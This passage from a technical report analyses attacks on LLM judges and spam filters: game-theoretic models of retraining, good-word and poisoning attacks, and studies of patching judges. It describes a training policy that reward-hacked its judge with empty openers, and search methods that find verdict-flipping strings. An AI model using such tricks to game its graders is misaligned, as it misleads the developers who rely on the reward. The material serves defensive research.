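| Adding words, with a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the attack-aware filter missed no more spam than the ordinary one had missed before the attack. In the two word-adding tests, the attack-aware filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Once spammers disguise nearly everything they send, a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

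This test favours the defence. The owner knows the spammer's costs and strategy exactly, while the spammer doesn't know that the owner has adapted.

Hardening could stop if the players reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither can gain by changing alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in a restricted version of their game, where every change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. They left the general case open. In the restricted version, the time needed to find the equilibrium grows polynomially with the number of possible messages, but a filter that checks for 100 words distinguishes 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 10³⁰. The calculation also needs the exact probability of each message. Even where an equilibrium exists, players who only respond to each other's last move may not reach it.

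### Why the repeated game cycles

Dalvi and colleagues then let the players keep responding to each other. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter from its decisions, then added to the spam the words that the copy scored as most innocent. The filter's owner responded with a new filter that accounted for the attack. In the version of the game where the spammer added words, the two never reached an equilibrium, and the owner's utility alternated between two values.

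Suppose "syntax" is a typical word in good mail. Spammers add it to their messages, so in the next round it is common in spam and no longer makes a message look legitimate. They then drop it and use other words. By the following round, hardly any spam contains "syntax", so a filter trained on the new mail treats it as a sign of good mail again. In the notation used earlier, *S*(1, 2) is low but *S*(1, 3) is high.

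This result assumes the spammer keeps modelling the filter as simple naive Bayes, even though the owner now uses something more complicated. Dalvi and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that the spammer's naive Bayes copy classified mail about as well as the real filter. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) criticises the original model for basing the spammer's strategy on the simple filter instead of the adaptive one. A spammer who planned against the real defence might not cycle in the same way. The cycle also depends on each copy learning only from the latest round's mail.

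Cycling didn't mean that the owner was losing. The attack-aware filter did significantly better than the ordinary one in every round.

### Two weak points and one guard

A much smaller game can cycle for the same reason. Suppose an LLM judge has two weak points, A and B, and its operator can guard only one at a time, perhaps because each guard also rejects some honest answers. A successful exploit is worth 10 to the attacker and a blocked one nothing. If the operator guards A, the attacker uses B. The operator then guards B, and the attacker goes back to A. This continues forever, because whichever points they choose, either the operator or the attacker would gain by switching.

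The operator can do better by choosing a point at random for each submission and keeping the choice secret. An exploit then works half the time, so its expected gain is 5. An attack that costs 4 still gains 1 on average, but one that costs 6 loses 1, so a rational attacker gives up even though both weaknesses remain.

With *k* weak points, of which the operator guards a random *m*, the expected gain is

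10(1 − *m*/*k*)

If the operator guards three of ten points, an exploit is worth 7 on average. Guarding four lowers that to 6, so an attack that costs 6 breaks even. The operator needs to guard five to deter it.

All four outcomes from the start of the report can occur in this game. If the operator can guard every point, the judge becomes robust. Guarding points at random leads to a stalemate at a level that depends on *m*/*k*, and always guarding the point attacked last leads to a cycle. If attackers find a new weak point each time the operator guards an old one, the result is displacement, and the gain stays at 10 however many points the operator has guarded.

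Random guarding works less well when the attacker can retry without spending more. An attacker that spends 6 to find an exploit and can then resubmit it freely will eventually get through, for a net gain of 4. A policy in training also spends nothing on each attempt, but when it tries an exploit it gives up the reward that an honest answer would have earned. Suppose that a correct answer also earns 10. On a problem that the policy solves honestly 70% of the time, honesty earns 7 on average and the exploit earns 5, so training favours honesty. On a problem that it solves 30% of the time, honesty earns only 3, so training still favours the exploit. Random guarding would therefore protect the judge mainly on problems that the policy can already solve.

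Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a more general game and also find that the defender has to randomise. Their attacker chooses among attacks with different rewards *r*₁ < *r*₂ < …, keeps the reward even if caught, and pays a penalty *c* when caught. The defender sets a threshold and flags everything that would earn an attacker at least that much. At equilibrium, apart from the ends of the range, the defender uses the threshold *rᵢ* with probability

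*βᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *rᵢ*₋₁)/*c*

If the penalty is 10, moving from an attack worth 4 to one worth 6 raises the chance of detection by 0.2. This raises the attacker's expected penalty by 2, which cancels the extra reward. Doubling the penalty would halve the extra detection needed, which is one argument for severe sanctions like ICML's. The attacker also randomises, mostly among the more rewarding attacks, choosing each in proportion to how often innocent users do the same thing. The added false alarms would then cancel the defender's gain from catching more attacks.

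The defender's random strategy guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker does, rational or not. But Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fit spam filtering, because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing. An exploit that a judge rejects during training also earns nothing. Their model is closer to a leaderboard that exposes a cheating entry after its developer has already received the publicity.

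An operator should also use a random number generator outside the judge rather than rely on the judge to randomise. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had language models play games with known equilibria, and gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium strategy is random. No model mixed its moves in the right proportions, including one that otherwise played about as well as the equilibrium strategy.

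### When retraining settles

In the guarding game, moving the guard once redirects every attack. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, calculated how much milder than this the reaction to a changed model must be for ordinary retraining to converge. In their framework, people respond to a model with parameters *θ*, and *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of the resulting data. Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that resulted from the previous model. The process has reached a stable point when retraining returns the same model.

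Their simplest example of failure resembles the guarding game. A model predicts a number *y* by choosing *θ* between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. However, *y* is 0 whenever *θ* is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Retraining makes *θ* alternate between 1 and 0, with a loss of 1 every time. It never reaches *θ* = ½, which would give a loss of only ¼.

To rule out such cases, Perdomo and colleagues use three quantities:

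- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters move by a distance *d*, the distribution of the data moves by at most *εd*. The distance between distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other.
- *β* is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
- *γ* is the curvature of the loss. The loss has to rise from its minimum at least as steeply as the parabola *γd*²/2.

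Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Each round multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so convergence is guaranteed when this factor is below 1. If *γ* = 1 and *β* = 2, that requires *ε* to be below 0.5. With *ε* = 0.4, the distance shrinks by at least a fifth each round, and at most 11% of it is left after ten rounds. With *ε* = 0.6, the factor is 1.2, and the guarantee no longer applies.

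An example adapted from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how repeated retraining can converge or fail to converge. The model is a single number *θ* between −1 and 1, the loss is −2*θz* + *θ*²/2, and attackers respond to the model by moving the data to *z* = −*εθ*. Retraining then replaces *θ* with −2*εθ*. If *ε* = 0.4 and *θ* starts at 1, it moves to −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51, and approaches 0. If *ε* = 0.6 and *θ* starts at 0.1, it moves to −0.12 and 0.144, and the swings widen until it alternates between 1 and −1.

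*ε* is larger when attacks take less effort. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants change their features to look more creditworthy, and the effort a given change takes is inversely proportional to *ε*. By the same reasoning, a judge should be harder to stabilize when language models make rewriting text nearly effortless.

The condition is easier to meet if some of the data doesn't depend on the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), a share *α* of the data comes from a source the model doesn't affect, and the limit on *ε* rises to *γ*/((1 − *α*)*β*). If half the submissions are honest and would be the same under any judge, the limit in the example doubles to 1. That half can still change for other reasons, such as a new generation of models that writes differently, and then the stable point moves too.

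Keeping old data also helps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves convergence for retraining that uses data from earlier rounds. With two rounds of data, the bound on how far each retraining moves the model is multiplied by √3/2, or about 0.87, so retraining can converge even when reactions to the model are somewhat stronger. This supports the earlier suspicion that forgetting contributed to the cycle in the spam game.

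All this assumes the operator sees the whole distribution. With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for full retraining requires *ε* < *γ*/(2*β*), and the number of examples needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of features. That is discouraging for text, which has many features, and for operators with few human labels.

### A stable judge can be a bad one

Retraining settles on a model that is best for the data it produces, but another model might produce better data. In Miller and colleagues' original example, the data follow the model instead of opposing it, so *z* = *εθ*. With *ε* = 0.4, retraining still leads to *θ* = 0. The loss after the data respond is −0.3*θ*², which is highest at 0, so retraining has settled on the worst model available. This happens because each round treats the data as fixed. The problem disappears here when *ε* is below *γ*/(2*β*),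 or 0.25.

The example shows only that stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, because data that follow the model in this way aren't an attack. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues describe a more adversarial case. To find infected computers that send spam, a network operator flags any machine that sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The attacker reduces the number of emails each infected machine sends until further cuts would lose more money than they save. The operator can't lower the limit without flagging too many innocent users, so neither side has a reason to change, and some spam continues.

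Retraining the same detector won't lower that remaining level of spam. If it is too high, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues recommend adding new features or making existing ones harder to fake. They also advise choosing features by how well they will work after attackers have adapted, since a feature that works well at first, such as answer length on AlpacaEval, may be useless later.

Repeated feedback from a judge can make answers worse even when nobody is attacking the judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a system revised its answers using feedback from an LLM judge that couldn't see the constraints the answers had to meet. On instruction-following tasks, the answers got worse with each round. The paper tested 81 predictions derived from control theory. Of these, 50 got the direction right but only 32 met the standard set in advance, so the theory is still a poor guide to the size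 of such effects.

### When there is only one equilibrium

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies a game in which the owner of an email filter and the senders of mail choose at the same time. It gives conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. If there are two and each side prepares for a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and Scheffer had published a uniqueness proof in 2009, but Kanzow found a flaw in it, so the three worked out these new conditions.

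At least one equilibrium exists if both players' losses are convex and smooth, both choose from closed, bounded and convex sets of options, and both pay a strongly convex penalty. The owner's penalty, with weight *ρ*₁, is for large filter weights. The senders' penalty, with weight *ρ*₂, is for large changes to their messages. For the equilibrium to be unique, the two losses also need to have the same curvature, and the penalties together must be large enough. In the version based on logistic regression, with all messages equally important, it is sufficient that

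*ρ*₁*ρ*₂ ≥ 1

There is also a technical condition, which holds if the effort needed to change one message doesn't depend on the others. If *ρ*₂ is 8, the owner needs a *ρ*₁ of at least 1/8. If rewriting takes a sixteenth of the effort, *ρ*₂ falls to 0.5 and *ρ*₁ has to be at least 2. A larger *ρ*₁ keeps the filter's weights small, so it can't rely heavily on any one word. As in Perdomo and colleagues' result, a settled outcome is harder to guarantee when changes take little effort.

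The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When Brückner and colleagues violated it by a factor of up to 4, every run still reached the same equilibrium. At a factor of 8 or 16, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria.

They also measured how much worse a filter performs when it prepares for an attack that doesn't come. Their measure, the F-score, combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that really is spam, and 1 is perfect. On mail from an email provider, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 when senders changed nothing and 0.912 when they played the equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and 0.925 in the same two cases, so it was steadier but about 0.03 worse when nobody attacked. On real mail sent after the training period, across four collections, it significantly beat logistic regression in 59 comparisons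 and lost in 5. Spammers had presumably changed enough by then for the extra caution to help.

### How well the assumptions fit LLM judges

Most of these games require each player to know the other's payoffs. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice, but thought players could make rough guesses. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider the assumption unrealistic in security, where attackers hide information, and suggest that defenders put probabilities on what attackers want and know. Even a rough guess can be difficult. When Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the spammers' penalty *ρ*₂ from the most recent mail they had, changing *ρ*₂ made almost no difference to the filter's results on that mail.

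A conference organiser would probably find it just as hard to estimate what an accepted paper is worth to its author. In training, by contrast, the developer chooses the reward and so knows exactly what the policy gains from an exploit, but doesn't know which exploits the policy can find.

That is a problem for any model with a fixed list of weak points. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) notes that the usual equilibrium concepts rely on well-defined sets of strategies. For an LLM judge, that set includes every text that fits in its prompt. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) says it is largely unknown how vulnerable judges are across models, attacks and search tasks, so the operator in the guarding game doesn't know *k*. Random guarding covers only the weak points on the operator's list, and an attacker who finds another one gets the full 10 every time.

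The classical models also assume rational players. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a leader-follower game, in which one player moves first and the other responds, but replaces the perfectly informed player with a language model that reasons from a prompt and its beliefs about the opponent. In *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), the people being classified misjudge probabilities in the ways psychologists have found in experiments. An equilibrium still exists in that model if the options form a closed and bounded set and the classifier's score changes continuously. Irrational attackers may therefore be less of an obstacle to an equilibrium than judges whose scores jump abruptly. Theorists have also applied leader-follower games to training. *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) cites STA-RLHF, which treats training on human preferences as a game of this kind between the policy and the reward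 model.

A less obvious requirement of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem is that the same model must always produce the same data. If an operator brought back last year's judge, attackers would have to behave as they did last year for the theorem to apply. But real attackers remember and share what worked, and a policy that has learned an exploit keeps it in its weights, so the old judge would probably produce worse data the second time.

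The smoothness conditions are the hardest to satisfy. A neural network's training loss isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to an LLM judge that an operator retrains in the usual way. Retraining could still work, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that the guarantee disappears if any one of its assumptions fails. Attackers can also react sharply to a small change in the judge. A small repair would make the judge that accepted a lone opening brace reject it, and every attacker using the brace would then have to switch to something else at once.

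A policy in training may react more gradually, because each update changes it only a little. If the developer updates the judge just as often, neither the policy nor the judge has much time to change before the other responds. This would make the reaction *ε* smaller in each round, but a policy that has just found an exploit can change quickly, and nobody has a practical way to calculate *ε* for a language model.

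## Experiments on spam filters: attack, retraining and poisoned training data

Experimenters can measure how much effort an attack takes, which game theorists have to assume. Statistical spam filters suit these experiments because they are simple enough for a researcher to see exactly why an attack works. A few researchers also retrained a filter after attacking it and measured how well it recovered.

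### How innocent words outweigh suspicious ones

A naive Bayes filter, like the one in Dalvi and colleagues' game, blocks a message if its word weights add up to more than a threshold. Each weight depends on how often the word occurs in spam and in good mail:

weight = log( *P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | good mail) )

Words that are more common in spam have positive weights, and words that are more common in good mail have negative ones. The total also includes a constant for the overall proportion of spam.

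Suppose spam and good mail are equally common, the threshold is 0, and a message contains two words that are each 20 times as common in spam as in good mail. With natural logarithms, each word has a weight of 3.0, so the total is 6.0 and the filter blocks the message. The spammer then adds words that are four times as common in good mail as in spam, each with a weight of about −1.4. Four of them bring the total down to about 0.4, and a fifth takes it below zero. The filter now accepts the message, even though it still contains both suspicious words, because enough words with small negative weights can outweigh a few with large positive ones.

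### Two filters trained on Hotmail's mail

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words must be added to a spam message to get it past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, better known as logistic regression, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled before May 2004. They tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in early May. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. With both filters set to block 10% of good mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

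They rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any set of words whose weights sum to −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through.

A spammer who can't test messages against the filter has to guess which words will make a message look legitimate. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Very common English words worked, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. The best guesses were words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages and noting which words change the verdict. A slower version of this attack also finds which of those words have the largest weights, but it took tens of thousands of test messages.

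| Attack | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| Test messages, any good words | 59 | 20 |
| Test messages, best good words | 29 | 9 |

The figures in the top row slightly understate how many words a spammer would need, because a spammer without feedback wouldn't know which source to use to choose them. The 112 words came from comparing spam with Reuters news articles, and the 149 from comparing it with old internet discussion posts. Each source was the worst choice against the other filter, where Reuters took 735 words and the discussion posts took 257.

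The maximum entropy filter made fewer mistakes on ordinary mail, but a spammer who could send test messages could beat it much more easily. It relied heavily on a few words. The word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate mail had a weight of −0.63, so adding that word alone lowered a typical spam message's score by almost two thirds of the amount needed to pass the filter. Naive Bayes gave no word a weight below −0.13. A spammer who was guessing would probably miss the few most valuable words, which may be why the more accurate filter held up slightly better in the top row. An operator therefore can't choose between two filters, or two judges, by their accuracy on ordinary inputs alone, and the better choice may depend on what the attacker can see.

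Lowd and Meek tried to correct this by retraining the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, much like the penalty *ρ*₁ in Brückner and colleagues' game. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words, which would raise the count from nine to between 14 and 18, still fewer than the 29 for naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have helped more, but Lowd and Meek expected it to make the filter less accurate when nobody was attacking.

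They also considered making the filter answer wrongly at random, so that spammers would learn less from test messages. They doubted this would work, because a spammer can send each test several times and average the results.

### Retraining against an attacker who stands still

Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split the 10,000 test messages in half and attacked the spam in one half, adding words to each spam message from a list of 1,000 good words until it passed. If 100 words weren't enough, they kept the original message. They added this half to the training data, retrained both filters, and attacked the spam in the other half.

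Before retraining, the attacks got 63% or 87% of the otherwise blocked spam past naive Bayes, depending on the word list, and more than 99.7% past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining, both filters blocked almost exactly as much attacked spam as they had blocked without any attack, with a loss of at most 0.15%.

But the attacker in this test did not probe the retrained filters for new words. The words added to the second half came from the same lists, which Lowd and Meek had made by probing the original filters. In the notation used earlier, the experiment measured *S*(1, 2), the success of old attacks on a newer filter, and not *S*(2, 2). Lowd and Meek also tried several ways of weighting the attacked mail and kept whichever did best on the test data, which slightly inflates the result. They called the experiments preliminary and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" operators can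 retrain faster than spammers can find new words. In Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, the spammer did respond to the filter, and the contest went in cycles.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, ran a similar test on 36,674 messages in chronological order. Adding 500 good words to half of the spam cut the share of spam that logistic regression caught from 98.6% to 56.7%. When the training spam also contained just ten good words per message, the filter caught about a third more of the attacked spam. They stress that this works only if new spam contains the same good words as the training spam.

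More recent data suggest how much that condition matters. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, used about 460,000 emails that entrants in a public challenge had written to make an AI email assistant take unauthorised actions. They trained a simple word-based classifier to predict which emails would get past the assistant's defences. Its F-score was 0.82 on a random sample of the same emails, but only 0.46 when it was trained on the challenge's first phase and tested on the second. A badly placed threshold caused part of the drop, but even the best threshold for the second phase would have raised the score only to 0.65.

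Jorgensen and colleagues designed a filter to work without examples of the attack. It divides each message into parts and blocks the whole message if any part looks like spam. The simplest version, which cuts the message in half, caught 97.2% of ordinary spam, but 67.3% when half of the spam messages had 500 good words added at the end. When the researchers targeted this design by scattering the good words through the message, it caught 50.6%. Ordinary logistic regression ignores where words occur, so it still caught 56.7%.

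A more successful version groups words by how suspicious they are, so added good words end up in the innocent group and can't dilute the suspicious one. It caught 92.7% of spam under the 500-word attack. In a harsher test, the attacker knew which words the filter used and added all the good ones to every spam message. This version caught 74% of the spam, and 23% of what it blocked was good mail. The three ordinary filters in the test caught less than 6% of the spam. A filter that ignored innocent words altogether was immune to the attack, but it caught at most 76% of spam even when nobody was attacking.

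### Poisoning the training mail

Retraining can also make a filter too strict. In Jorgensen and colleagues' tests, once the training spam contained 30 good words per message, good words started to count as evidence of spam. A filter trained this way could block legitimate mail that contains those words, and an attacker can cause this deliberately.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a free filter based on Graham's ideas. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can only send emails, and the organisation correctly labels them all as spam. But each email contains tens of thousands of words typical of ordinary writing, so training on it makes the filter treat ordinary writing as suspicious.

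With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. At that error rate, most users would gain nothing from the filter and might turn it off, which would let all the spam through. A follow-up paper, *Misleading Learners*, also demonstrated a poisoning attack that gets spam into the inbox directly.

The attacker's 1% of the messages contained far more than 1% of the text. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. In a message to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one email.

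Nelson and colleagues proposed a more general defence. Before accepting a message for training, the operator trains small filters with and without it and compares how many other messages each classifies correctly. This caught all the mass-vocabulary emails and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against a narrower attack, in which the attacker tries to block one future email, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam containing words that email is likely to use. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails, although the test used only 20 targets. The defence missed this attack because the damage affects a message that hasn't arrived yet. It would still reduce total harm considerably, since the broad attack it stops blocks a third of the mail, while the narrow attack blocks one email.

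Two years earlier, Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) had reviewed the evidence for both poisoning and good-word attacks. He noticed that companies selling statistical filters said poisoning didn't work, while companies selling other kinds said it did. In one experiment he reviewed, researchers added common English words to the spam in a filter's training data. The share of blocked mail that was spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

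He also tried a new attack that filled a filter's records with spam messages that each contained a single meaningless word. This lowered the probability the filter assigned to every real spam word. The attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered, and the filter became slightly better at recognising good mail. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He hadn't seen Nelson and colleagues' attack, which needs far fewer messages. But Mason wrote in 2008 that he hadn't seen spammers use the very similar common-word attack in the four years since researchers described it.

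Spammers eventually poisoned training data with false labels rather than long word lists. Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) reports at least four large-scale attempts on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that Gmail's filter would learn to accept them. Bursztein doesn't say how much damage the attempts did. He recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, and testing each new filter on a fixed collection of past attacks and normal mail before launch. These tests would also reveal a cycle in which retraining makes the filter vulnerable to an old attack again.

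### Why inboxes stayed usable

Laboratory attacks have continued to defeat spam filters as the filters have changed. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, cite an attack that changed individual characters and cut accuracy on a standard collection of email from 99% to 40%. They also cite a report that Yahoo, like Gmail, catches 99.9% of spam.

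Part of the difference comes from the mail in the experiments. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added common English words to one short spam message and gave two filters 1,000 versions of it. With 100 added words, SpamBayes accepted 943 as good mail and labeled the rest unsure. After training on the original spam message, it still accepted 735. The other filter, CRM114, accepted none, even with 400 added words.

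Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, repeated the test on SpamBayes. When he trained the filter on similar public collections of mail, it accepted 781 of the 1,000 versions with 100 added words. When he trained it on his own mail, it accepted none of 21,000 attacked messages, across three training methods and up to 400 added words. The attack still left the filter unsure about 22% to 50% of the messages with 100 added words. In the same email discussion, Pitt (2004) suggested that good mail from public collections contains many more common words than one person's mail does.

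This supports Graham's early argument that personal filters are hard to attack because each one learns different words. But it can't explain why Hotmail and Gmail remained usable, since they filter mail for millions of people. Lowd and Meek also trained one filter for everybody, and it collapsed.

The large providers were better protected because, as described earlier, they also checked who was sending the mail. Meyer objected that Wittel and Wu had removed a lot of information from their test message, which had only a sender and a subject line above its text. *PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such information can help, using 29,142 emails. Padding with good words reduced the F-score of a word-based Bayesian filter to 0.02 and that of a neural text classifier to 0.73. A detector that compares an email's headers, links and key phrases with one another scored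 0.96 with padding and 0.97 without it. Shang and colleagues didn't design an attack against this detector, so the result shows only that it resists padding. Many LLM judges receive only the text, so they are in much the same position as the filters that failed.

Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report in *The War Against Spam* that Gmail also avoided sorting the spam folder by how suspicious each message was, because the order would have helped spammers who sent test messages. This wouldn't have stopped Lowd and Meek's attack, which needed only the filter's verdict, but it would have kept spammers from using the order to find good words faster.

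Laboratory tests therefore exaggerate the danger to a whole mail system, because they isolate the part that attackers can change most easily. Field records may exaggerate a filter's strength, because they include only the attacks that spammers tried. Wittel and Wu observed in 2004 that most spammers still disguised words or broke them up instead of attacking the filter's statistics, and expected them to try stronger attacks only when the gain seemed worth the effort. A filter could therefore have kept inboxes clean for years despite having a weakness that a test with nine words would have revealed.

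## Tests of hardened judges against known and new attacks

Research on image classifiers showed how much a security test depends on the attack used. A classifier may mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice, and many groups published defences that stopped the attacks then in use. Athalye and colleagues in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, designed attacks specifically for such defences, and most of the defences failed. Adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly generate new attacks on a model during training and teach it the right answer to each, remained partly effective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models, where stronger attacks tailored to the defences got past protections against jailbreaks (prompts that make a model do what it was trained to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material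 the model has to read).

An attack on an LLM judge can adapt to the judge or to the judge's defence. The style-editing program described earlier adapts to the judge. To adapt to a defence, it would have to rerun its search with the new filter, warning or retraining in place. Few studies of judges have tested attacks that adapt to the defence, so most of the success rates below probably make the defences look better than they are.

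### Measuring overfitting to known attacks

A judge overfits to known attacks if hardening teaches it to reject the attacks in its training data but not others. The size of the problem is the gap between two success rates, both measured on the hardened judge:

gap = success of held-out or adaptive attacks − success of attacks used in hardening

In the earlier notation, this gap is *S*(2, 2) − *S*(1, 2) for fresh attacks on the round 2 judge. The hypothetical judge in the first section had a gap of 37 percentage points in round 2 and 59 in round 4.

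The gap between the success rates of known and held-out attacks after hardening is hard to interpret without the rates before hardening, because the held-out attacks may have been weaker from the start. Suppose that known attacks now always fail and held-out attacks succeed 30% of the time. If held-out attacks also succeeded 30% of the time before hardening, the judge's new defenses have not generalized to them. If they used to succeed 98% of the time, hardening has stopped most of the held-out attacks that used to work, even though the gap is the same.

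A small gap can also mislead when the held-out attacks closely resemble the known ones, as they did in Lowd and Meek's retraining test.

### One patched judge and a later test

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the weakness described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when a training run failed. They were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only a generic opening phrase, which the judge marked as correct despite having the right answer for comparison.

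They then tested ten such responses on five sets of questions. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the rest were phrases that announce a solution without giving one. These responses ignore the question, like the null model's text on AlpacaEval. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 12.4%. GPT-4o's highest acceptance rate for a single phrase on one question set was 53.6%.

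A list of banned phrases would not have been enough. A phrase similar in meaning to one of the openers also fooled GPT-4o, on 16.1% of grade-school maths problems. Two other simple fixes gave mixed results:

- Zhao and colleagues asked the judge to reason before answering and took a majority of five verdicts. This lowered the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9%, but raised that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.
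- They removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the response with the reference answer. The rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question.

Their main repair was retraining, starting from 160,000 graded examples that another team had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. They added 20,000 examples in which they had cut a model's solution off after its first sentence and labelled it wrong. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data. The smaller of the two resulting judges, Master-RM-7B, accepted the ten responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. It agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM.

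Ordinary training as a judge accounts for most of this resistance. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model and lacks only the 20,000 extra examples, accepted the ten responses just 1.1% of the time on average and 11.5% at worst. The extra examples removed most of the remaining errors, which looks like some generalisation, since a punctuation mark has little in common with a truncated sentence.

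*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later tested both judges with strings found by a program. The program shows a language model a question, collects its most likely short continuations, and keeps those that change a judge's verdict from "No" to "Yes". A policy in training could plausibly write such strings, because language models assign them high probability. In 22 of the 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four problem sets, at least one string worked on more than 90% of problems.

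They also tried strings found on general-purpose models against judges built for grading. The table gives the share of problems on which at least one string fooled the judge.

| Problem set | Multi-sub RM, ten old responses | Master-RM, ten old responses | Multi-sub RM, new strings | Master-RM, new strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| MATH (high-school maths) | 0.55% | 0.00% | 10.77% | 9.63% |
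| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.18% | 8.86% |
| MultiRLVR (many subjects) | 0.63% | 0.02% | 2.48% | 2.33% |

Master-RM's false-positive rate is 2 to 10 points higher on the new strings than on the old responses. Multi-sub RM does almost as well as Master-RM on the new strings, so the patch fixed the weakness that Zhao and colleagues found but gave little protection against similar ones.

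The new strings have an advantage in this comparison, because there are many more than ten of them and only one has to work. When Li, Wu and Liu added them to a real but incorrect solution, instead of replacing the whole answer with them, Master-RM accepted none. But they had found the strings on other models, and a search run directly against Master-RM might well succeed more often.

The two studies also report different results for a third judge, Omni-Judge. On MATH, Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space 49.4% of the time, while Li, Wu and Liu report 0.01% for all ten responses together. The two teams may have prompted the judge differently. False-positive rates from different studies are therefore not safe to compare, and the table above is useful mainly because both judges went through the same test.

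### Variety matters more than quantity

Li, Wu and Liu themselves then hardened three judges by training each on 10,000 examples, including strings found on models from the judge's own family, such as Llama or Qwen. They held out the strings found on other families for testing. In one recipe, they used the training strings in the same proportions as the search had found them. In the other, they sorted the same strings into nine kinds by surface features and weighted each kind equally.

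| Judge | Training recipe | Held-out success before | Known attacks after | Held-out attacks after | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | As found | 30.4% | 0.0% | 32.3% | 32.3 |
| Omni-Judge | Nine kinds equally | 30.4% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | As found | 98.3% | 3.7% | 0.4% | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | Nine kinds equally | 98.3% | 3.8% | 0.6% | −3.2 |
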